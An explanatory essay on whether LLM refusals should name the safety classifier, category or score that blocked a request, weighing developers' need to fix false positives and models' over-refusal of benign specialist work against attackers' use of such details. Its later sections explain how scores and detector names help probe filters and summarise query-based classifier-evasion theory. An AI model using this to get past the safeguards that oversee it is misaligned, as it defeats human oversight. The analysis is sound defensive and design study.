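# Whether LLM refusals should name the safety classifier and category that triggered them

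## What happens when a request is blocked, and who sees the reply

The companies that run large language models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, also run safety classifiers. A safety classifier, or detector, is a separate program that reads a prompt or an answer and can block it, whatever the model would have done. Most businesses use these models through an API, which lets one program call another. The company running the model is the provider, the business sending requests is the developer, and the people using the developer's product are the end users.

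When a classifier blocks a request, the provider can tell the developer only that the request failed, or it can add the policy area, the classifier's name or a numerical score. These details help honest developers whose harmless requests were blocked, but they also help anyone sending test requests to find out what the filter lets through.

### The path of a request

A chemistry teacher might plan lessons with an app built on someone else's model. The teacher types, "Which household cleaners should my pupils never mix, and why?" The app adds its own instructions and sends the whole text to the model's provider.

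An input classifier checks the prompt first. If the prompt passes, the language model starts to write its answer in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Many services stream the answer, sending each token as soon as the model produces it, so an output classifier has to check the answer before it is complete. If neither classifier blocks the exchange, the app receives a complete reply and shows it to the teacher.

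*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes such a pair of classifiers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. After every token t, the output classifier estimates the probability p(t) that the full answer will turn out harmful, given the text so far. The service stops the stream the first time p(t) exceeds the blocking threshold τ. One high reading is enough, even if the rest of the answer would have been harmless, because the service cannot reverse a decision to stop.

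Checking every token need not be slow. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) presents a classifier with publicly downloadable weights. The classifier adds a small scoring layer to the internal state of a compact language model, so a single pass over the answer produces a verdict at every token. Its predecessor had to write out a label for each verdict, so checking every token would have multiplied the computation.

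OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a two-tier system for biology. A fast classifier first checks whether the content concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model decides which category in a list of biological threats it falls under, if any. Together they scan the user's messages, calls to outside tools and the final answer. The classifier that blocked a request may therefore be two programs, and the text that triggered them may be something the end user never typed.

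The teacher sees none of the answer if the prompt is blocked, but may see half a paragraph that breaks off if the answer is blocked. Anthropic's developer documentation page *Refusals and fallback* tells developers to discard such fragments. When OpenAI suspects a user of breaking its rules, it may hold back the streamed answer while it runs extra checks, and no text appears if a check fails. Flagging an answer and stopping it are also separate pieces of engineering. In tests by Sharma and colleagues, a coding error let participants receive up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

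### Detector, category, score and threshold

Suppose the input classifier blocks the teacher's question. The detector is a classifier for chemical weapons, and the category (the policy area the service assigns the block to) is "chemical". Using invented numbers, say the question scores 0.62 and the threshold is 0.60. If the threshold were 0.70, the question would have gone through.

This block is a false positive because the policy allows the request. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifiers from rules that list "explaining high-school chemistry" and the properties of household chemicals as harmless, and acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals as harmful.

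A category therefore names the subject of a request and should not be read as a judgment that the user did something wrong. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) notes that topics on policy lists in general, such as cyber abuse, violence and self-harm, each cover both harmful and legitimate requests, so a classifier has to tell the two apart within each topic. A teacher who sees "chemical weapons" on the screen may still feel accused.

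Some services report a coarse severity level instead of a decimal score. Microsoft, whose Azure cloud service hosts models for other companies, grades hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm as safe, low, medium or high. Its detectors for prompt attacks, which are attempts to get a model to break its rules, return only yes or no. Microsoft also lets customers adjust the filters on some models. A developer who set the threshold learns less from a severity level than one who has to guess the threshold.

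### A classifier block is not a model refusal

The language model can also decline a request itself. This is a model refusal, and the model generates it like any other answer. A classifier block comes from outside the model, which may never have received the prompt. According to Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals*, a classifier block carries a machine-readable marker, while a model refusal is plain text. In a third case, a request fails a validation check and returns an error.

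Without such markers the two are easy to confuse, partly because models have often refused in stock phrases. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), which classifies the ways models decline, collected 144 unexplained refusals from GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model. Of these, 72% were the same sentence: "I'm sorry, I can't assist with that request." A provider's generic message for its filter would use much the same words. Newer models vary their wording and give reasons.

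Refusal formats also vary across providers, so they don't reliably show what happened to a request. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) asked several models to repeat Wikipedia articles and recorded which ones they declined. When GPT-4.1 declined, it always did so in prose. GPT-5 sometimes did the same, but at other times the API returned an error about an invalid prompt. DeepSeek's API often labelled its blocks as invalid requests even though the requests were correctly formed. The researchers had to compile lists of typical phrases and search for them to count the refusals written in prose.

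A model's own explanation is also weaker evidence of why a request was refused than a classifier's category. In the first round of that study, GPT-4.1 declined 166 times and gave the length of the text as the reason in 103 of those cases. When the researchers later shortened such texts and tried again, some went through, but the model declined others and again gave length as the reason. Dai and colleagues doubted that length was the real reason.

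Mistaking a block for the model's own answer distorts measurements of its ability. *EnigmaForge* (Eisner, 2026) tested 25 models on harmless logic puzzles hidden in old letters and receipts. Filters blocked Claude Fable 5.1 on 585 of 600 attempts, and the model scored between 0.91 and 1.00 on the 14 that got through. Counting the blocks as wrong answers would have put a very capable model at the bottom of the table. Eisner could report the blocks separately because they were recognisable as blocks.

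Other papers count filtered prompts differently. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (2026), which compares models' stated policies with their behaviour, counts prompts that Microsoft's filter blocked before generation as refusals, but flags them as filtered. *Are Open-Weight LLMs Ready for Social Media Moderation?* (2026) collected yes-or-no verdicts on posts from models and recorded every filtered post as a "yes". That is a defensible guess, since the filter and the task were both meant to detect harmful content, but the model did not give that verdict.

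### A ladder of possible replies

The possible replies differ in how much they disclose, and each normally includes what the less detailed ones disclose. The right-hand column shows what the teacher's app might receive.

| Rung | What the reply discloses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No notice | An ordinary-looking answer, perhaps vaguer than usual or from a weaker model |
| 1 | Generic message | "This request could not be completed." |
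| 2 | A classifier, and not the model, stopped the request | "A safety classifier stopped this request." |
| 3 | Category | The same, plus "Category: chemical" |
| 4 | Detector and severity | The same, plus "Detector: chemical weapons, input. Severity: medium" |
| 5 | Exact score or matched text | The same, plus "Score: 0.62", or the words that triggered the block |

Rung 0 gives a hostile tester the least information, but it also leaves an honest developer unaware that anything needs fixing. It also makes refusals hard to count. Dai and colleagues found answers that failed to do the task without admitting it, and left them out of their refusal rates. Anthropic avoids this rung when it passes a blocked request to another model, because the reply names the model that answered.

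At rung 1, the developer knows little more than that something went wrong. In August 2025, developers in an OpenAI forum thread titled *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?* were puzzled by an error message that their prompt had potentially violated the usage policy and that they should try a different prompt. The message didn't name a policy area. An earlier version of Anthropic's documentation, *Streaming refusals*, shows rung 2, where the reply marks the block but doesn't explain it. Anthropic's replies now usually include a category, which puts them on rung 3.

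On the higher rungs, Microsoft can return the category, the severity and a true-or-false field showing whether the filter acted, and OpenAI's *Safety best practices* says developers can request moderation scores along with generated text. Rung 5 includes both scores and matched text. A score shows how close a request came to the threshold. Matched text shows which words to look at, which is usually what the developer wants to know about a long document.

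### Who reads the reply

Provider staff can see the most because they can look up the server's records. To find the right record, they often need a request ID, a code returned with the reply. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* asks people who report a mistaken block to send this code if they have it, along with the exact message and the time. Details left out of the reply can therefore still help fix the problem, provided that someone at the provider answers the report.

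The developer has the most at stake. When an organisation's requests to GPT-5 repeatedly reach high risk levels, OpenAI emails it a warning and may cut off its access if they continue, usually after seven days. The company recommends that developers attach a stable code to each end user so that OpenAI can block one person without blocking the rest. A developer who cannot tell which requests trigger the filter will struggle to prevent these warnings and blocks. But a developer account doesn't prove good faith, since an attacker can open one too.

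End users see whatever the developer chooses to show them. The sample code in Anthropic's *Stop reasons and fallback* prints only that Claude was unable to process the request, and leaves the category in the data returned to the developer's program. The provider's choice of rung therefore sets the most that the developer can pass on. The teacher's app could receive rung 3, store the category for its engineers and show the teacher rung 1. In a provider's own product, such as ChatGPT, the provider chooses both the rung and what the user sees.

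The last recipient is software, since many replies go to programs that act on them before any person looks. These include agents, which carry out a task over many steps. Anthropic's *Handling stop reasons* explains how an agent built with its tools can detect a block from a field in the result. Programs need fixed codes and handle prose poorly. Anthropic also warns developers that the wording of its explanations can change, so they should display the text but not write code that depends on it. The same documentation describes an automatic retry in which the category determines which other model, if any, receives the blocked request, so the category is useful even if no person reads it.

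Software can mishandle a block that isn't labeled as one. A program may mistake the error for a network fault and keep resending the request, or it may store a partial answer as a complete one. Anthropic returns a success status code for blocked requests, so a monitoring system that counts only errors will miss them.

### The case for each side

How far up the ladder should a reply go, and for which of these readers?

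The case for detail starts with false positives, which providers admit happen. Anthropic says in its list of categories that benign security, biology and machine-learning work can trigger a block, and OpenAI says in *Cybersecurity checks* that its safeguards may occasionally flag legitimate security research. Without detail, the developer has to guess what triggered the block. In *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts*, Potash (2026) gave models 1,024 encyclopedia paragraphs at once, and the filter of Moonshot, a Chinese provider, rejected three of them, on Taiwan's navy, a purged intellectual and a detained Hong Kong activist. The errors did not identify the paragraphs, so Potash had to repeatedly halve the document block and resubmit it to isolate each one. A reply with the matched text would have made this search unnecessary.

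A detailed reply also lets outsiders check the filter. François, Péran and colleagues (2025) point out in *A Different Approach to AI Safety* that developers cannot compute some standard measures of a classifier's accuracy when an API withholds its probability scores. End users benefit too. Dai and colleagues cite user studies in which people generally preferred refusals that came with an explanation and an alternative.

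The case against naming the classifier and category is that attackers also read the replies. In its GPT-5 system card, OpenAI expects people seeking to cause severe biological harm to work mainly by "persistent probing", which means sending many varied requests to learn where the limits lie. They can use a category to identify which detector to work around, and an exact score to see whether their last change of wording brought them closer to the threshold, even while every attempt still fails. OpenAI leaves details that attackers could use out of its public account of these safeguards, and Sharma and colleagues omitted some of theirs for the same reason. A provider gains little by withholding such details from its publications if its replies gradually reveal them.

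The harms are also unequal, since wrongly blocking a teacher wastes some of the teacher's time and may lose the app a customer, whereas a successful attack on a biological-weapons filter could kill people. Defenders of detail can answer that most blocks concern less serious matters, and that Potash found the three paragraphs without help from the error message, as a patient attacker could have done. The provider usually cannot tell from a single request whether the sender is the teacher or the attacker, so both receive the same reply. The disagreement is therefore about how much time each rung saves an honest developer fixing the problem, and how much it saves an attacker looking for a way past the filter.

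## Finding out what a developer needs to fix a wrong block

Most of the requests a classifier blocks can be harmless, even if it labels almost every request correctly. Very few requests break the policy, so a small error rate on the harmless ones can produce more blocks than all the harmful ones together.

### Why most blocks can be wrong

Suppose a service receives 1,000,000 requests a day, and 1 in 10,000 of them breaks the policy. Its classifier catches 95% of the violating requests and wrongly blocks 0.1% of the allowed ones. These numbers are invented, but they describe a good classifier.

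| | Requests per day | Share blocked | Blocks per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating | 100 | 95% | 95 |
| Allowed | 999,900 | 0.1% | about 1,000 |

The classifier blocks about 1,095 requests, and about 1,000 of those blocks are false positives. That is 91%. In general, if b is the share of requests that violate the policy, c the share of those that the classifier catches, and f the share of allowed requests that it blocks, then the share of blocks that are wrong is

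f(1 − b) / [f(1 − b) + cb].

Catching more violations hardly changes the share of blocks that are wrong. If the classifier caught all 100 violations, that share would only fall from 91.3% to 90.9%. To bring it down to 50%, the classifier would have to block no more than about 1 in 10,500 allowed requests, roughly a tenth of the error rate in the example.

The share of violating requests matters just as much. If 1 request in 100 broke the policy, only about 9% of the blocks would be wrong. The 91% figure therefore doesn't estimate any real provider's record, but it shows why a block is weak evidence against the person who sent the request.

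Agents run into wrong blocks more often because one task may take hundreds of requests. If each harmless request has a 0.1% chance of a wrong block, independently of the others, a task of 200 requests has an 18% chance of at least one. Real errors are less evenly spread, because requests from one app share the same instructions and subject and so tend to pass or fail together.

### What providers have published

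Providers have published rates far higher than 0.1% for specialist material. Sharma and colleagues ran Anthropic's classifiers on chemistry questions from two standard tests of language models. The classifiers wrongly blocked 1.50% of the questions from MMLU, which resembles school and college exams, and 26.05% of those from GPQA, which is written at graduate level. A filter that most other developers never notice could therefore block a quarter of the requests from an app for chemistry researchers. The same team found that the classifiers did not refuse a significant amount of general user traffic.

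Sharma and colleagues also found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes at the same level of resistance to attack. They attributed the high rate on hard chemistry mainly to the classifiers' limited ability and expected the rate to fall as models improved. Their figures date from January 2025.

*BioFirewall* (2026) tested how models screen biological sequences. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to engage with 37.6% of the benign sequences and 82.8% of the toxins, while Claude Opus 4.8 refused 6.6% and 76.4%. A model can therefore refuse nearly as much dangerous material with far fewer mistakes. The results show that honest specialists get a disproportionate share of wrong refusals, but they don't give the error rate of any provider's classifier, because the refusals came from the models themselves.

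OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes the classifiers the company placed around a coding model in early 2026 and says it expected them to affect "a very small portion of traffic". A number would be more useful, because one request in a thousand would fit that description, and in the example above that rate made nine blocks in ten wrong.

### Three cases from developers

Developers' complaints show what developers do with the information they get, but not how common wrong blocks are. People rarely post on a forum about requests that went through, and readers usually can't check that a blocked request was as harmless as its sender believed.

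In August 2025, GPT-5 was rejecting one developer's prompts that worked on GPT-4. The developer described the problem in *Why are simple prompts flagged as violating policy?*, the OpenAI forum thread with the error message that named no policy area. Creating a new project and a new access key made no difference. An OpenAI employee then suggested sending only the word "Hello" to check whether hidden template text was causing the block. "Hello" failed with the same error for this developer, and for another user a few hours later. It was still failing six days later.

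OpenAI staff eventually explained in the thread that the system used the same "invalid prompt" message for three different causes. The text might break a content rule. A classifier might have detected signs of an attack, or of an attempt to copy the model by training another one on its answers. Or OpenAI might have restricted the whole account. Rewording the prompt can help with the first two, but it can't lift an account restriction. Yet every developer who got the error saw the same advice to try a different prompt, and another forum member warned that repeated failures could lead to an automatic ban. Nobody in the thread established which cause applied. Support staff later asked for an organisation ID and closed the request when they got no reply, although a log already posted in the thread contained one.

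A policy category would have helped little here, because "Hello" doesn't belong to any. The developer needed to know whether the problem was in the request or the account.

Microsoft's Azure service gave one developer an absurd category for a blocked exchange. Pierre-Yves (2025), in *False Positives in Azure OpenAI Content Filtering*, described a French chatbot instructed to ask new users whether they preferred the formal or the informal word for "you". The filter blocked the exchange as "Sexual (medium)". Pierre-Yves reworded the questions, added an explanation to the instructions, compared French with English, studied the filter's logs and tried to change its settings. False positives were much more frequent in French than in English.

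The error message referred to generated content, an easily missed detail which suggests that the filter had flagged the chatbot's answer, not the instructions Pierre-Yves was examining. A clearer label for input or output might have led him to check the right text.

A moderator on Microsoft's forum recommended raising the severity threshold for the category, reporting the mistake, and using blocklists. Blocklists are an odd suggestion, since they normally add terms to block. The advice about thresholds was more useful, and it depended on the label. From "Sexual (medium)", a developer knows which of the four content filters to adjust and that it must let medium readings through. Another user replied that the filter was flagging half of a set of publications on wartime Sri Lanka for violence. The category described the subject correctly, but the user complained that summarising such reports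 should be allowed.

Azure has also had the opposite problem, a refusal with no label. Yoshioka (2025), in *Azure OpenAI*, found that GPT-4.1 refused the name of a Japanese sweet, *dorayaki*, when its first part was written in one Japanese script but accepted it in another. Yoshioka had already turned off every content filter. A moderator replied that the model itself had probably refused, so the filter settings would have had no effect. The moderator was guessing, and a label distinguishing classifier blocks from model refusals would have settled the question.

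The third case concerns GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model that OpenAI considered unusually capable at cyberattacks. When classifiers detected suspicious activity, OpenAI sent the traffic to GPT-5.2, a less capable model, and the user still got an answer. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (5 February 2026) warned that this could affect developers and security professionals while OpenAI calibrated the classifiers. *Cyber Safety* acknowledged that the system might occasionally flag legitimate work, or work unrelated to security, and asked users to report rerouting errors. OpenAI did not publish the number of errors.

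In *GPT-5.3-Codex being silently routed to GPT-5.2?* (2026), one affected user reported that the tool slowed down during the afternoon of 12 February and its answers began to feel different. The user turned on detailed logs and found GPT-5.2 named as the model that had answered. OpenAI was still adding on-screen notices at the time, starting with a test version of its command-line tool. Without a notice, it is hard for users to tell what a slow answer means. In the forum thread *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, one person hoped that slow answers were only a launch-day problem, while another blamed false cybersecurity flags for locking people out.

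These posts show that after an unannounced switch (rung 0 on the ladder), a developer can spend hours looking for a bug in working code. They don't prove that the classifiers were wrong about any particular user. OpenAI was also applying many of these checks to whole accounts, so editing one prompt might not have restored the better model. The company said it planned to check individual requests instead in most cases.

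Naming the policy area doesn't help much if a developer has sent thousands of requests and can't tell which one it refers to. In *My Pro 5x Account Received a False "Cyber Abuse" Warning Email*, a developer who knew the category still had to ask which request had triggered the warning, which policy it had supposedly broken, and whether a manual review could remove the warning.

### Which repair needs which detail

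The developers in these cases tried most of the available repairs. Two of those repairs involve text that end users never see. The system prompt contains standing instructions that an app adds to every request, and a retrieved document is one the app looks up and adds to help the model answer. The table gives the lowest rung of the ladder that points a developer to each repair.

| Repair | What the developer has to know | Lowest useful rung |
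|---|---|---|
| Appeal to the provider | That the request failed, and its request ID | 1: generic message |
| Switch to another model | That a classifier stopped the request, and the network and code are working | 2: classifier named as the cause |
| Apply for verified access | Which policy area the block concerns | 3: category |
| Change a filter setting | Which filter to adjust; a severity level also shows how far | 3: category |
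| Edit the system prompt | Which lines deal with the flagged subject | 3: category, or 5 if the category doesn't fit the text |
| Remove a retrieved document | Which document triggered the block | 5: matched text |

A developer can attempt any of these repairs with less information, but only by guessing. For example, OpenAI staff suggested that GPT-5 users switch to GPT-4o, which they could do without knowing why their prompts had failed. The table shows which repair the reply makes obvious.

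To fix a wrong block, a developer mostly needs to know the category. OpenAI has separate verified-access schemes for cybersecurity and biology, and its advice on rewriting a blocked request also depends on the subject. It advises security developers to ask for a defensive result and leave out unnecessary details of an attack, and biologists to concentrate on prevention or analysis and leave out procedures. A developer who sees only "This content can't be shown" has to work out which advice applies. That is easy for a company that only does security work, but much harder for one that runs a general assistant with thousands of different users.

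When a retrieved document triggers a block, the category doesn't identify which paragraph was responsible. Finding one blocked paragraph among 1,024 by repeated halving, as Potash did, takes ten rounds. The refusal could give the paragraph's number, which would make the search unnecessary without quoting any of the text.

An honest developer who searches for the trigger by halving a document and resubmitting the pieces will also send many similar requests, many of them blocked, which a provider may mistake for probing. OpenAI's extra checks on an account can cover every request, including those unrelated to security or biology, and new activity that looks risky can extend them. A developer who isn't told what triggered the checks may therefore prolong them by trying to find out.

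No repair in the table needs an exact score. A severity level is enough to adjust a filter with three or four settings. An exact score would help only if the developer could set a decimal threshold.

The ladder doesn't include whether the block applied to a single request or to the whole account, which developers in the GPT-5 and Codex cases badly needed to know. If the account is restricted, the developer can stop editing prompts and instead appeal or apply for verified access.

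### What explanations do for end users

The person using the app can't change a filter setting, so an explanation helps them mostly by affecting how they feel about the refusal and what they do next. Two experiments have tested the effect on how users feel.

In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) recruited 480 people in the United States, who rated 3,840 replies in all. Each participant read a question and a harmless or malicious reason for asking it, then saw a prepared reply. The reply either refused in a few words, refused with a reason, offered safer information, gave a vague partial answer, or answered in full. Participants rated each reply on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, transparency and frustration.

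Participants rated bare refusals worst. They rated refusals with a reason higher, especially on transparency, and vague partial answers highest of all the refusals. On the positive ratings, vague partial answers had less than half the negative effect of a bare refusal. The supposed motive for asking made very little difference. Whether the reply matched the participant's expectations mattered most.

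The partial answer's success makes these ratings hard to use for designing an error message. Zheng and colleagues defined it as a reply that seems cooperative but is deliberately vague and never openly refuses, which puts it at rung 0. People may like it partly because they don't notice the refusal, in which case they won't report a false positive.

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied repeated refusals in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*. They showed 599 people in the United States 18 questions each, with prepared answers. One group saw no refusals, and the others saw two or four. Half of the people who saw refusals got only a sentence saying the system was unable to answer. The rest also got a short reason, either that the system had found too little relevant information or that the information conflicted.

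When participants saw two refusals, giving the reason raised average satisfaction with them from 1.23 to 1.91 on a scale from 1 to 5. When they saw four, it rose only from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not statistically significant. Participants were still less satisfied with explained refusals than with false answers, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than the true ones. Refusals also did not make the system seem more careful, since people who saw them did not rate its other answers as more accurate.

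Which of the two reasons participants read made no measurable difference, so it is unclear whether they valued the information or just preferred a longer sentence. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* cites an earlier study, by Wester and colleagues in 2024, in which people also found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than informative ones.

Neither experiment tested a category label such as "cyber" or "chemical". The reasons given were ordinary sentences, and in the study by Nahar and colleagues they concerned missing knowledge, not safety. Neither team measured whether people tried again or managed to correct a request. The closest either came was asking participants whether they would use the system in future. Participants rated the replies as users, so the results give app designers some reason to explain a refusal but are little evidence of what a developer needs. A direct test would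 be to give developers the same broken app with different error replies and time the repairs.

### When the category itself is wrong

A category comes from the same classifier that made the mistake, so it may be wrong too. If the refusal had named the category "sexual", Pierre-Yves might have looked for indecent wording that wasn't there, and a user who saw the label might have wondered what kind of chatbot they were using.

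How much harm the label does depends on the classifier's error. In the Sri Lankan case, the classifier apparently identified the subject correctly but was wrong about whether the request was acceptable. The label "violence" then leads the developer to a sensible repair, such as changing the threshold for that category. With the French chatbot, the classifier got the subject wrong, so the label is a poor guide to which words to edit.

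Even then, "Sexual (medium)" correctly identifies the filter that acted, and the filter's setting applies to the classifier's verdict whether or not that verdict is true. An absurd label is also good evidence for an appeal. A developer who reads that a question about forms of address is sexual can stop doubting the app and report the filter. The GPT-5 developers spent days testing prompts and accounts because their message made no specific claim they could dispute. Generic messages can also mislead, as the advice to try a different prompt did.

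The risk is greater when software acts on the category before anyone has read it. An app that suspends every user whose request comes back as "cyber" will also suspend users the classifier flagged by mistake. Providers can discourage this by stating that the category comes from a classifier and may be wrong. OpenAI similarly explains on its help page that a safety notice does not by itself mean the company has found a violation.

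## Estimating what each detail tells an attacker

Every reply from a filter gives the user some information, since even a generic message shows that the request failed. Information theory measures this information in bits. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.

### Counting the bits in a reply

A person learns more from a reply they could not have predicted. Entropy is the average amount they learn. If the possible replies have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, their entropy in bits is

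H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …).

The term −log₂ p is the surprise of a single reply, where p is the reply's probability. It is 0 bits for a certain reply, 1 bit for a reply with an even chance, and about 10 bits for a reply with a 1 in 1,000 chance. The formula weights each reply's surprise by p.

A reply that can only be "block" or "pass" carries at most 1 bit on average, and only if the classifier blocks half of the requests. The average falls to 0.47 bits at a block rate of 10%, and to about 0.01 bits at 0.1%, the rate for allowed requests in the earlier example of a million requests a day. Ordinary users therefore learn almost nothing about where the filter's limits lie, and people whose requests fall near those limits learn the most. The 1-bit maximum covers only the reply's stated content, and its timing and format can reveal more.

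### What the name of a category or detector adds

Suppose an attacker sends requests about chemistry and the classifier blocks half of them. The attacker chose the subject, so they are already 95% sure that a block will carry the label "chemical", and they give the other 5% to a single alternative, "biology". The entropy of the label is

−(0.95 log₂ 0.95 + 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 0.070 + 0.216 ≈ 0.286 bits.

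Only the blocked half of the requests get a label, so naming the category adds 0.5 × 0.286, or about 0.14 bits per request. In general, a detail that appears only on blocks adds the block rate times the detail's conditional entropy given everything the sender already knew.

The average doesn't show how much the information depends on which label appears. The attacker learns only 0.07 bits from the expected label but 4.3 bits from the unexpected one, which may reveal that they have been worrying about the wrong detector.

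The calculation also assumes that the attacker is equally unsure what the label will be before every request. If so, the labels would add about 143 bits over 1,000 requests. But if one category applies to the whole series, they can add no more than 0.286 bits in total, because the attacker can predict the rest after seeing the first few. An attacker who keeps to one subject is probably closer to the second case.

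An honest developer often knows much less than an attacker about which category a request will trigger. Pierre-Yves had no reason to expect that a question about French forms of address would count as sexual. A developer who thought Microsoft's four content categories equally likely would learn 2 bits from the label on each block, seven times as much as the attacker in the example. This is a good argument for naming the category, but it is weaker for a company that works only on chemistry, which can guess the label as easily as the attacker can.

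The name of the detector can be more useful to an attacker. Suppose a service has one detector for dangerous subjects and another for attempts to trick the model, and the attacker thinks each is equally likely to have caught a disguised request. Naming the detector then gives 1 bit per block, or 0.5 bits per request. This information is useful because it shows the attacker whether the subject or the disguise caused the block.

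Honest developers can need the same fact too. The GPT-5 users whose "Hello" failed faced three possible causes. If they thought all three were equally likely, a message naming the right one would have given them about 1.6 bits of information.

### Why a severity on allowed requests is different

A category appears only when the classifier finds a problem, but a service can attach a severity or score to every reply. Suppose it grades each request as safe, low, medium or high, blocks medium and high, and all four grades are equally common. The grade then carries 2 bits of information. One bit is the decision to block or allow, and the other separates medium from high among the blocked requests and safe from low among the allowed ones.

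| What the sender sees | Assumption | Bits per request |
|---|---|---|
| Block or pass | The classifier blocks half of the requests | 1.00 |
| The same, plus the category | The sender is 95% sure of the category | 1.14 |
| The same as the first row, plus the detector | Two detectors are equally likely | 1.50 |
| One of four severities on every reply | All four are equally likely | 2.00 |
| A two-decimal score on every reply | All 101 values are equally likely | 6.66 |

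The table is misleading about severity, which gives an attacker a different kind of information from the category, as well as more of it. Severities are ordered, unlike categories, so they can show whether a rewording brought a prompt closer to being allowed. For example, the teacher's question about cleaners scored 0.62 against a threshold of 0.60. Suppose the teacher rewords it twice and the new versions score 0.61 and 0.75. A service that returns only the decision and the category gives the same reply all three times. If it also returned the score, the teacher could see that the first change helped a little and the second made things worse.

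Scores on allowed requests also show an attacker how close each request is to the threshold and whether a change moved it closer. Without the scores, requests that would score 0.58 and 0.20 look the same because both pass. The attacker can learn this without triggering any blocks, which draw a provider's attention and lead to bans, so the risk is very low.

Coarse grades reduce the problem but don't remove it. The sender sees a change only when the score crosses from one grade to another. In the four-grade example, a sender who sees the grade move from "safe" to "low" learns that the next step may be a block. Azure's severity fields can reveal this too.

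The same warning is useful to an honest developer whose app is drifting towards the threshold, so withholding it has a downside. But none of the ways to fix a wrong block depends on it.

### Why bits do not measure the cost of an attack

Sometimes the number of bits does predict how much work a search takes. Potash's search for each blocked paragraph among 1,024 needed 10 bits, and each round of halving the set supplied one bit, so it took 10 rounds.

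An attacker looking for wording that passes has no fixed list of candidates to halve with each reply, so entropy gives only a minimum number of requests. Picking out one of N equally likely possibilities takes at least log₂ N divided by the bits per reply. If the category added 0.14 bits to every reply, an attacker who wasted nothing could succeed with 12.5% fewer requests. With the detector's name, they could succeed with a third fewer. These percentages don't apply to real attackers, who waste most of their requests. The savings also depend on whether the information is relevant to what the attacker needs to find out, so a detail that adds fewer bits can save more requests.

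Requests also differ in price. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, proposed to measure an attack by

cost = Q_total × c₀ + Q_flagged × c_flagged,

where Q_total is the number of requests, Q_flagged is the number that the classifier flags, c₀ is the small cost of sending any request, and c_flagged is the extra cost of a flag, such as a suspended account. The title refers to a puzzle about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall while breaking as few eggs as possible.

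Suppose, with invented numbers, that c₀ is 1 and c_flagged is 1,000. An attacker who sends 1,000 requests and has 500 blocked incurs a total of 501,000 and learns at most 1,000 bits. A second attacker sends twenty times as many requests, 20,000, but has only 50 blocked. This attacker incurs a total of 70,000, about a seventh as much, and learns at most about 500 bits.

The formula also applies to honest developers, because Debenedetti and colleagues define a flagged query by the classifier's decision, not the actual content.

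### The theory of getting past a filter

Research on how many requests an attacker needs began with spam. *Adversarial Learning* (Lowd and Meek, 2005) formalized the question. A spammer has an ideal message that the filter blocks and another that it lets through. The spammer can submit any message to the filter but learns only whether it passes. A cost function a(x) measures how much worse message x serves the spammer than the ideal one, for example by counting the changed words. The minimal adversarial cost is the lowest a(x) among messages that pass.

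The cost function makes the problem hard because a spammer needs an email that passes the filter and still sells the product. Anyone can write an email that only passes the filter. Similarly, harmless questions easily pass a language model's filter, but an attacker wants one that passes and still gets a harmful answer.

Lowd and Meek considered a family of filters learnable by an attacker if some algorithm always finds a message of minimal cost, and the number of queries it needs grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features, such as the words the filter looks at. They also allowed a weaker version, in which the message may cost up to k times the minimum.

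They proved that linear filters, which add up a weight for each feature and block a message if the total exceeds a threshold, are weak in this sense. If the features can take any numerical value, an attacker can get as close to the minimal cost as they like with polynomially many queries. If the features are yes-or-no, such as whether a word appears, even determining whether one feature can ever change the verdict is NP-complete, and so notoriously hard. Yet the attacker can still find a message that costs no more than twice the minimum, so getting past a filter can be much easier than understanding it.

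Other filters make it hard for an attacker to find the best message that gets through. If a filter lets through only two messages and the attacker already has the worse one, they can find the better one only by luck or exhaustive search. Such a filter would be useless for email, though.

Lowd and Meek then simulated the attack on two spam filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages. They limited the attacker to lists of common or random English words. With lists of 1,000 words, the median attack took between 9,000 and 25,000 queries, depending on the filter and the list. With 23,000 words, it took 119,000 queries against one filter and 261,000 against the other, and the worst case took about 6.5 million. For more than half of the disguised messages, the number of word changes was within 17% of the minimum. In 16% of runs against one filter and 28% against the other, the attack could not start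 because it never found a word that changed the verdict. Lowd and Meek had designed their algorithms to be easy to analyse and expected that an attacker who knew the field could use far fewer queries.

*Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2010 report; journal article 2012) extended the theory to filters for which either the blocked region or the allowed region is convex. A region is convex if a straight line between any two points in it stays inside it, as in a ball but not a crescent. Linear filters are a special case.

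Let D be the number of features and L the number of halving steps needed to reach the desired precision. If the blocked region is convex and the attacker's cost is the sum of the changes to each feature, then

L + (2⌈√L⌉ + 1) × 2D

queries are enough, where ⌈√L⌉ is the square root of L rounded up. No algorithm can guarantee success with fewer than D or L queries, whichever is larger. For a filter with 1,000 features and L = 16, this means that 18,016 queries are enough and that 1,000 are the least any method could promise.

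For the same filter, the number of queries an attacker needs can depend heavily on the attacker's cost function. If that function is straight-line distance, getting within a factor 1 + ε of the minimum takes at least α^((D−2)/2) queries in the worst case, where D is the number of features and α = (1 + ε)² / ((1 + ε)² − 1). For a result within twice the minimum, ε is 1 and α is 4/3, so the worst case takes at least 1.3 million queries with 100 features and more than 2 trillion with 200.

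These bounds don't apply directly to a modern safety classifier, because nobody has shown that its blocked region is convex. Nelson and colleagues also list obstacles for a real attacker, who may not know which features the filter uses, may get noisy replies, and can only query with real emails, not arbitrary points in a mathematical space.

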